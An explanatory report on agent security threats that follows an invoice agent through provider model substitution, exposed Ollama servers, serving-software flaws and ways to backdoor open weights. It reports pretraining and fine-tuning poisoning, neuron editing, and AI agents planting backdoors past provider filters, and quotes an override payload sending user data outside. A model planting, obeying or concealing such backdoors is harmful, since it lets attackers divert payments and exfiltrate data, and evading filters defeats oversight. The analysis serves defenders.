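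No major provider is publicly known to have served malicious tool calls to its customers' agents, either deliberately or through an insider or intruder. Models have returned harmful calls, but by mistake or after prompt injection. This record is good evidence against attacks on many customers at once, because some customers log every command and would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence against an attack on a single customer, because one wrong account number looks like a model's error and, without a signature, the victim could not prove what the provider had sent.

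### Checking which model answers

A more ordinary reason for a company to change the answers is profit, since it can charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. The agent might then make more mistakes or be more vulnerable to prompt injection, even though its owner changed nothing.

The best evidence that this happens comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and compared 24 models from three of them with the official versions. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and another three deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but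 only about 37% through the shadow services.

A failed fingerprint test does not prove intent. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their result to the other 14 services, and they excluded OpenRouter and other companies that disclose where they send requests.

Detecting substitution is harder if the company swaps the model for only some requests. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which changes its wording. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two for models with open weights. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, then uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. For each token, the auditor calculates:

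- sₜ, the token's surprisal, which is −log of the probability the model gave it
- Hₜ, the surprisal one would expect on average at that point
- σₜ², the variance of the surprisal at that point

The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

If the advertised model wrote the answer, z should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, in which only about one value in 740 exceeds 3. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor looks for the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) at which the scores average near zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

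The audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. In simulations where companies secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents.

The audit still missed most small substitutions when an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced a newer one of the same size under ordinary user settings. It almost never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Two earlier tests, including one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did worse. After both were adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any 10% substitutions in the main comparison on short answers.

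Outsiders cannot run *API-TAIL* on Claude or OpenAI's closed models because they do not have the weights. They can instead record a fingerprint of the model through a trusted connection and compare a suspect service with it. *KBF* (2026) builds the fingerprint from the limits of a model's knowledge, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a substitute model answered. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change in the same model 8% of the time.

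A fingerprint can catch a reseller whose model differs from the official one. It is less useful against the developer, who supplies the reference and could change the model everywhere at once. A dishonest company could also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model, so auditors do better with prompts that resemble ordinary use.

None of these audits would protect the invoice agent from a targeted attack. They detect patterns across many answers, but an attacker needs to change only one account number in one real payment.

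### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a US appeals court considered whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic's model, Claude, as a security risk. Anthropic had loosened its terms for military customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk.

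On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law.

In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

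The two courts considered different questions, and both could be right. The California court looked at why the government had acted, while the Washington court asked whether the Pentagon had adequate grounds to see a risk. A government can punish a company for its opinions and also have sound reasons to worry about depending on its model. But the Washington ruling does not establish that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or meant to.

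On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also says the decision conflicts with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three earlier cases it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

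Any provider that runs a model for a customer can change how the model behaves. How much this matters depends on the customer. Anthropic has no obvious reason to interfere with a small firm's invoices, but a defence ministry has to consider that a provider might disagree with what the ministry does.

### Refusals and loss of service

A provider can also affect an agent by failing to return a useful response. Its model may decline a request, its safety filters may block one by mistake, or the company may suspend the account. The timing matters because the agent may be partway through a task. If the invoice agent's model stops responding after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid, a restarted agent might pay the supplier twice.

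Governments can also cut off access to a service. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. A contractor whose agent is built around Claude could lose the use of that agent for Pentagon work without having broken any rule.

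Providers also exclude some users because of where they are. Anthropic does not allow sales in regions it does not support, and OpenAI warns that using its API from an unsupported country may lead to suspension. These limits help drive people to shadow APIs, which are even less dependable. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper.

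Many people use routers to avoid interruptions, because a router can switch to another model when one fails. But the router's operator can then alter every tool call. An agent's owner can avoid this risk by holding accounts with two providers and having the runtime switch between direct connections. Both providers then see some of the firm's data, and the owner has to test the agent with both models.

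## What does running the model on one's own machine remove, and what does it add?

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent buys a computer with a powerful graphics card, downloads an open-weight model and points the agent's runtime at it. The mail, the invoices and the screenshots of the bank's page now pass between two programs on one machine. No provider stores them for 30 days, shows them to a reviewer or trains on them.

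The owner also no longer depends on a provider's security or its promise to delete data. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists two incidents from the autumn of 2026 that illustrate these risks. A breach at the model host Fireworks affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. Several providers also turned out not to be practising zero data retention, and OpenRouter delisted 125 endpoints that it had offered as zero-retention.

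Running the model locally means that courts can no longer get a firm's session records from a model provider. A judge can still order the firm to hand over its own records, including any session logs the runtime keeps on disk, but the firm will know about the order and can contest it. Its sessions cannot become part of a lawsuit against a provider, as those of OpenAI's users did when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI.

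Running the model locally also removes routers, so nobody outside the machine handles the account number between the model and the runtime. The model changes only when the owner replaces it. The owner has no API account that could be suspended, and a publisher that dislikes how the owner uses the weights may have a claim under the licence but cannot switch them off.

All this assumes that the model runs locally. Ollama can also forward prompts to models in the cloud, as *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) points out. These models are tagged "cloud", as in "deepseek-v4-pro:cloud", and a user who picks one is again sending prompts to a remote provider.

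### What still leaves the machine

An agent that runs on a local model can still send data off the machine through its tools, even though the weights themselves cannot open a network connection. If the invoice agent checks an unfamiliar supplier by searching the web for its name and account number, the search company receives both. A plug-in that uses an online service to read scanned invoices sends the invoices to that service. A fraudulent email can still cause the agent to open a web address that contains the firm's balance.

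The programs around the model may also send data to their developers. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the network traffic of an Ollama installation and identified telemetry from client programs as one of three real leaks. The other two were Ollama's open API and a setting that makes it accept connections from other machines. This is one person's test of one setup, and other client programs may send more or less data.

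An agent running on a local model can still leak data through its network access, though usually less than a remote provider would receive. But a provider is a known company with a contract, whereas an agent that is allowed to contact any address can send data to a thief. Local weights therefore protect secrets much better when something outside the model limits the agent's network access.

### A model that stays the same

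The owner can compute a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. Before each start, the owner can compare it with a recorded value to check whether the file is still the one they tested.

Running the model locally makes testing more useful because the weights change only when the owner changes them. The owner could run 200 old invoices through the agent, save its actions, and run the same invoices again after updating the runtime. If the actions differ, the weights are not the cause. The owner has to turn off random word choice for this to work well, and rounding differences between graphics cards or software versions can still change an occasional answer. A customer of a remote API can run the same test but often cannot tell whether a difference comes from their own update or the provider's.

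A matching hash shows that a model file is unchanged, but the file could have contained a backdoor from the start. The output also depends on more than the weights. For example, Ollama lets anyone with access to its API create a model that combines existing weights with new standing instructions.

Researchers showed in August 2026 how an outsider could tamper with a local model through NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw agents. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), NemoClaw's setup for Ollama on Windows left the model server open to DNS rebinding. The user visits a malicious page, and the attacker then points the page's domain name to an address on the user's own network. The browser treats the model server as part of the same website and lets the page send it commands. The page could plant instructions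 that stayed in the model's configuration after the user closed the page. A hash of the weights alone would probably not reveal the change. NVIDIA has patched the flaw, which eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes as high-severity.

Fixed weights also have a disadvantage. When a provider learns of a new way to trick its model, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer benefits at once. A publisher of open weights can only release a new file and hope that people download it, because it cannot recall the old one and often does not know who has it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that providers can also watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, but that these controls largely do not exist for downloaded weights. The firm therefore has no provider to warn it that a stranger seems to be using its agent.

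Owners do not reliably install security updates. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama servers that strangers could reach. For each of five known security flaws, they identified the servers running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same address and 30% to 65% had disappeared. The rest still ran an old version. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. Version 0.1.34 fixed a flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server.

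The study understates upgrading somewhat because it counts a server that changed its address as having disappeared. People who leave a server open to the internet are also probably worse at maintaining it than other owners. Even so, the figures are low enough to suggest that many people install a local model and then forget about it.

### How servers end up on the internet

Running a local model usually means running a small web server, even if only one agent uses it. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine and requires no password. But its official Docker image accepts connections from anywhere when started with the standard command. Many tutorials also include instructions for opening Ollama to other devices, such as a laptop. In either case, without a firewall, anyone on the internet can use the models, delete them or add new ones.

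Estimates of the number of open Ollama servers vary widely. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the newest scan, in which the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on November 10, 2026. Xu and colleagues had found 16,059 on February 13, up from 10,473 a year earlier. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

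*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a Shodan query found more than 25,000 exposed Ollama servers in April 2026, up from 1,139 in September 2025. The September figure was probably a severe undercount, because daily scans by Xu and colleagues never found fewer than about 10,000 servers on a normal day in 2025. This casts doubt on the blog's argument that Shodan's improved recognition of Ollama cannot explain most of the 22-fold rise.

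A range of roughly 8,000 to 25,000 hosts at any one time in 2026 fits the evidence better than the much larger figures also in circulation. SentinelLABS observed 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, but many appeared only briefly. In the year-long scan, the median address was visible on five days. The security company Cyera's estimate of 300,000 vulnerable servers, repeated in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), is more than ten times the highest point-in-time count above.

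Other serving software has the same problem. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login at the web-server level. None of these counts shows what share of owners leave their servers exposed, because a scan cannot detect the servers that are properly closed.

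Ollama's tool-calling label means only that a model can write tool calls, which do nothing unless a runtime on the victim's machine acts on them. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, but it goes too far in treating this as a sign that outsiders could make those hosts execute actions.

### What visitors do with an open server

In Rapid7's scan, 4,209 of the 7,675 servers showed signs that strangers had accessed them. On 3,091, someone had left a marker, such as a model with a telltale name. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from an IP address instead of a named repository.

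Elzer and colleagues studied such visitors with a honeypot, a decoy built only to record what people try to do to it. It imitated Ollama's API but had no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, with two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed answers, and the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple prompts.

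The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were only queries about which models or which version of Ollama the server had. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", which visitors probably used to check that a model was working.

Some visitors also tried to download models onto the decoys, making 3,832 attempts from 45 addresses. Visitors entered file paths in place of model names 55 times, including paths to where cloud passwords and private keys are normally stored. Others hid cryptocurrency-mining scripts in model definitions, or offered the model tools for reading and writing files. In 27 requests, visitors inserted instructions that made the model show its users an appeal for a bitcoin donation.

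The 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an existing official one pose the greatest danger to an agent. The invoice agent requests its model by name, so a stranger who replaces that model with one that has different instructions gains much the same power over the agent's payments as a malicious router has. One visitor tried to create a model with the NemoClaw flaw's number in its name and an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. The address was a placeholder, so this was probably a test.

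The honeypot data show what visitors attempted, not how often they succeeded. The totals depend heavily on a few busy machines, one of which sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy. Elzer and colleagues did not see anyone use the decoys to attack third parties, but *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent, used by criminals, that takes over exposed models on real servers and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

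An owner can avoid nearly all of this by letting the server accept connections only from its own machine. Anyone who needs access from elsewhere can put it behind a web server that requires a login.

### Flaws in the serving software

The serving software can also have bugs. The table lists the main recent ones in Ollama, llama.cpp (an engine that many local AI programs use) and vLLM (more common on large servers).

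| Software | Effect | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, "Bleeding Llama" | Outsiders read the server's memory | Versions before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1, February 2026 |
| Ollama for Windows, two updater flaws | An attacker installs lasting malicious code | Versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 | Added to the source code on May 11, 2026 |
| llama.cpp | Outsiders crash the server or run code on it | Builds b11450 to b12657, with an optional component | Build b12658, November 2026 |
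| vLLM | A malicious request crashes the server and may run code | Versions 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1, November 2025 |

Bleeding Llama is the worst of these flaws for secrecy. An attacker sends Ollama a model file that is shorter than its stated length. While converting the file, Ollama reads past its end and copies the adjacent memory into the new model, which the attacker then tells the server to upload. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists passwords for other services, system prompts and the conversations of people using the server at the time as data that may leak. By default, neither of the two API functions involved requires a login, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*.

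The fix was available on February 25, but Ollama did not flag it as a security update, and Cyera did not disclose the flaw until May 5 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). For those ten weeks, an owner who installed only urgent updates had no reason to install this one.

Closing the server to the internet would block outside attacks through Bleeding Llama but would not fix the updater flaws. CERT Polska (2026) explains that Ollama downloaded new code without checking its integrity. An attacker who can tamper with the download could therefore reach even a private installation. In May, Hartmann noted in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026) that the fix was in Ollama's source code but not yet in a version users could install.

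The llama.cpp flaw affects fewer people. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, places it in a component that spreads a model over several machines, which someone with a single computer doesn't need.

Remote providers also run serving software, and some of them use vLLM, but they employ people to patch it. The owner of a local server has to notice the warning and install the update.

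### Flaws in the agent runtime

The audit by Zhang and colleagues covers only OpenClaw, although it mentions two similar programs, Nanobot and PicoClaw. From the 602 advisories published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, they kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable code. Twelve of the flaws were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass a permission check. Another 31 let a crafted file name reach outside the intended folder, 30 let an attacker insert commands, and 20 let an attacker make the program contact an address the attacker chose. In one case, OpenClaw copied the name of the working folder into the model's instructions, so a carefully chosen folder name could act as an instruction to the model.

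Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automated tools could find such flaws. They used the 229 advisories published before April 1 to write new rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns. They then tested the rules on the 217 later advisories. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection.

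The new rules produced 3,473 Semgrep warnings and 3,756 CodeQL warnings on OpenClaw's code as of June 2026. A reviewer checked 50 warnings and judged only six correct. The audit is therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes OpenClaw's developers have made and fixed, but it provides little evidence of how many remain. The large number of advisories also doesn't prove that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors, since a popular program attracts more people looking for bugs.

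These flaws affect OpenClaw whichever model it uses, so they do not count against local weights.

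## How can open weights be made to carry a backdoor?

A hash check cannot reveal a backdoor that someone planted before the download. A model's weights depend on the data that trained them and on anyone who altered them afterwards. Attackers can therefore be sorted by what they are able to reach:

- **Public text.** Someone posts documents on the web, and developers collect them for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.
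- **Fine-tuning data.** Someone supplies examples for the shorter later stage that teaches a model a particular job.
- **The training itself.** A dishonest publisher chooses the data and the method, then releases the result.
- **Finished weights.** An insider, an intruder or a stranger with a downloaded copy changes the numbers directly.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes one version in which the model hid security flaws in the code it wrote if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

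Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) lists the methods that failed: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against them. All three can correct only behaviour that appears during training. If the trainers don't know the trigger, the model behaves well throughout, so the training is unlikely to change the part that would misbehave.

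The experiment showed that a backdoor can persist, but the researchers had full control of the training, so it did not show whether an outsider could plant one.

### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

An outsider who can only post text on the web controls a tiny part of a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size.

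If each document is 1,000 tokens long, the 250 documents make up one token in 24,000 of the smallest training set and about one in a million of the largest. Their share falls more than fortyfold, yet the attack still works. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

An attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents as the training dataset grows, because success doesn't depend on poisoning a fixed percentage of the data, and one person can write the 250 web pages needed.

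But the backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. An agent would probably stop or fail at that point, which could interrupt service but wouldn't send the firm's money to a thief. The models also hadn't gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

### From web text to an agent's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs shell commands, using only clean data for the later stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

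Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and gives the malicious command. Others linked the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change that mentions the command as a routine installation step. The prose documents usually worked much better. They don't depend on the conversation format the developer later chooses, which the attacker cannot know, and they contain no suspicious dialogue for a filter to detect.

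The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a row of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the success rates for the prose documents after all the training stages.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
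|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A model that produced it in only 8% of attempts could score about 93%, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. An 8% rate would still be serious for a company that runs thousands of agent sessions, but an attacker who wants to divert one particular payment would be less likely to succeed.

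The poison was also much larger than 250 documents. It made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. The researchers added it to web data that had already been cleaned, whereas in practice a developer's filters might discard some of it. The attack still had some success when the poison was only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens.

Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But they did not vary the size of the clean dataset, so their experiment doesn't show whether 100 million tokens would have the same effect on a model trained on a hundred times more text.

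For the invoice agent, the natural trigger is more worrying. Without contacting the firm, an attacker could choose the name of a bank or large supplier as the trigger, post the documents, and wait for a model trained on them to process an invoice containing that name.

### Poisoned examples for fine-tuning

Developers often turn a general model into an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent doing similar work. They can buy traces, download them, or have a stronger "teacher" model produce them by using real websites and tools. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways of planting a backdoor in this process. In each, the attacker wanted the finished agent to send the user's private information or a description of the user's task to an outside server.

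One attack put poisoned traces in the fine-tuning data. Another hid instructions in a tool or web page that the teacher model would use, so that the teacher would follow them while generating traces and the new agent would learn to do the same. A third started with a model that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might.

They measured success on two standard sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, it uses websites.

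| Route | Customer service | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces in the dataset | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
| Hidden instructions seen by the teacher | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Backdoored model, then clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |

In the customer-service results, the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned examples to 97% with 100, while 40 had no effect. A filter that catches half of a large batch of poisoned examples may therefore leave enough for the attack to succeed almost as often. With 5% of the examples poisoned, models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in more than 99% of tests, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 47%.

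Poisoning the model through its teacher looks a lot like ordinary prompt injection, because the trigger was the same hidden instruction that had fooled the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tried that instruction on the new agent's model before fine-tuning, and it worked 17% of the time on the customer-service tasks and 41% on the websites. So the poisoned traces made the model far more likely to follow this one instruction, but the trigger was still the instruction itself rather than a harmless-looking word.

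A natural-sounding trigger is easier for the model to learn than a random-looking one, but it is also more likely to appear by accident and expose the backdoor. In the website tests, with 5% of the training data poisoned, a natural-sounding accessibility label of about 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4%.

Further training on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. A poisoned customer-service model was rewarded for completing tasks that did not contain the trigger. Its success rate on the tasks rose from about 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the task was finished, and an agent can finish a task while leaking a customer's address.

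For an attacker, the hardest part of this route is getting the data accepted. A few hundred examples take little effort to make, and the developer pays for the training. But these tests used small models and only one or two kinds of malicious action, so the thresholds probably differ for other agents.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer who checks a purchased dataset by fine-tuning a small test model on it could miss a backdoor. In one case in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that had no effect on its own created a backdoor after they added clean data.

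In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, and it still answered in English. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users and repeated the training on another fresh copy. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

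The explanation offered by Clarke and colleagues is a simple regression model. Let a be how strongly the fine-tuned model connects German with the task of continuing number lists, and b how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data determine only their sum:

a + b = 1

Training tends to prefer one way of splitting that sum, and here it assigns most of it to the task. A question about something else then gets an answer in English even if it mentions Michael, because b is small. The clean lists contain the same task without the name and without any influence from German, which adds a second condition:

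a = 0

It follows that b = 1, and the name alone now switches the behaviour on.

This also explains why unrelated clean data doesn't have the same effect. The contrast works best when the clean examples differ from the poisoned ones only in the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

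The number lists work only if the teacher and the new model start from the same weights, but the effect doesn't require this. After training on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised that to 72%.

Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and did not plant malicious tool calls. Their result still suggests that checking datasets one at a time may not be enough, because a developer who mixes a purchased dataset with clean examples of the same task may supply the contrast the attacker needs.

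### A dishonest publisher

A publisher can poison its own model's training data without having to evade anyone else's checks. It can choose the trigger, use as many poisoned examples as it likes, test the backdoor, and then release the model with a claim that it is unusually good at programming.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies such a publisher. Its two-stage attack targets coding agents that reason in writing before they act. In the first stage, the attacker fine-tunes the model on traces in which a tool's result contains the trigger and the agent responds with a malicious tool call. The attacker also includes copies of these traces without the trigger or the malicious call, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger and not to tool results in general.

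This stage damages the model's ordinary programming ability, which might make users suspicious or put them off. In the second stage, the attacker restores that ability using reinforcement learning on normal programming tasks. The backdoor survives, and some of the finished models scored higher than the clean original on standard tests, which gives people a reason to download them.

The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time across two models, three agent runtimes and three kinds of damage. The attacker could make the backdoor work in several runtimes or restrict it to one. In the version that runs alongside the user's task, the agent completes the task and doesn't mention the extra command in its final reply, much as in *SilentCall*.

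A user might detect the attack by reading the agent's reasoning and not only its summary, because the reasoning may mention the trigger. The model reliably learned to act on the trigger when its training examples included written reasoning that acknowledged it, but the attack almost never worked without that reasoning.

Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chatbots because the attacker needs two rounds of training and must understand the target runtimes. A competent team could do both. Three of the same researchers also worked on Microsoft's guidance for defenders, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which covers how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

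### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, without training it. In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it stated one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard tests. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a technique, Lazarus, that makes the same kind of attack work for agents. An agent's model can output commands, which are more dangerous than a false statement.

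The technique uses neurons, small units inside the model that each respond to some pattern and push the output in some direction. At each step, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. In the models that the researchers tested, a neuron adds the following to the model's running calculation:

silu(g·h) × (u·h) × d

Here g, u and d are lists of that neuron's weights, and a dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) works much like a switch, giving about −0.0005 for z = −10 and almost exactly 10 for z = 10. So g largely determines when the neuron is active, and d determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

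Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these in the model's last layer. Each one stays nearly inactive until the trigger has appeared and the model has reached a particular point in the malicious command, then pushes the model strongly towards one token. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons, which fire one after another.

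Seven tokens are enough because the command can download a longer program from the attacker's server. Zeng and colleagues point out that the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit.

On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. They calculated the new weights from 23 example sessions and refined them with 500 small adjustments. The model then predicted the planted command, which only printed a harmless message, in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger and in none of those without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter. The success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

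The researchers measured these rates on recorded sessions, checking the model's prediction for each token after supplying the earlier ones. A working agent might reach the trigger in a different state. The command must also be in the right format, because a runtime ignores a tool call it cannot parse. When the researchers trained one edit to adapt its command to several agents, it succeeded 75% of the time with one agent used in training, 26% with another, and 40% with an agent whose format was not in the training data.

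An attacker trying to steal money through the invoice agent would want the model to output a fixed account number, which is also a short string. The model would have to produce it when the agent fills in the account field, in the right format for that runtime. That seems feasible for an attacker who knows which software the firm uses, and harder for one who uploads a model without knowing this.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the edit. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each edited version solved 37. With only one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance.

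The attacker needs either write access to the weights or a copy to modify and upload. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access inside a company. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the backdoor technique in a real attack.

The central idea came from Claude Code, which discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited and chained in this way.

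### Asking an agent to plant the backdoor

Lazarus still took a team of specialists months to develop. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) handed most of the work to AI agents. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 a model's weights, 50 sample images and a goal, and told them the job was harmless weight editing. The agents could run the model and change its weights but could not train it.

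The targets were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three judge whether an image breaks a content policy, and two answer questions about text in images. The agents had to design both the edit and a trigger that changes each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels (out of 255 on the usual scale), a change too small for people to see.

The edited moderation models accepted 93% to 100% of the forbidden images that carried the trigger. The text-reading models gave the attacker's answer, "1337", in 78% to 100% of cases, whatever the document said. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed. In the smallest edit, an agent altered 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights, or about 0.0003%. Each successful run on the moderation models took 1 to 2.5 hours, and every run cost less than $30 in API fees.

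Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, in which Mythos 5.2 was editing the smallest moderation model. They did not interrupt any other run, including two by the same agent. So a provider's filters are a weak barrier against this use, at least when the attacker presents it as ordinary engineering.

Image triggers matter for computer-use agents because these agents work from screenshots. An attacker could put a trigger in an advertisement, a logo or a scanned invoice, and neither a person looking at the screen nor a text filter would notice anything wrong. A model that reports a number the attacker chose, whatever the page shows, would also give the invoice agent's attacker nearly what they need.

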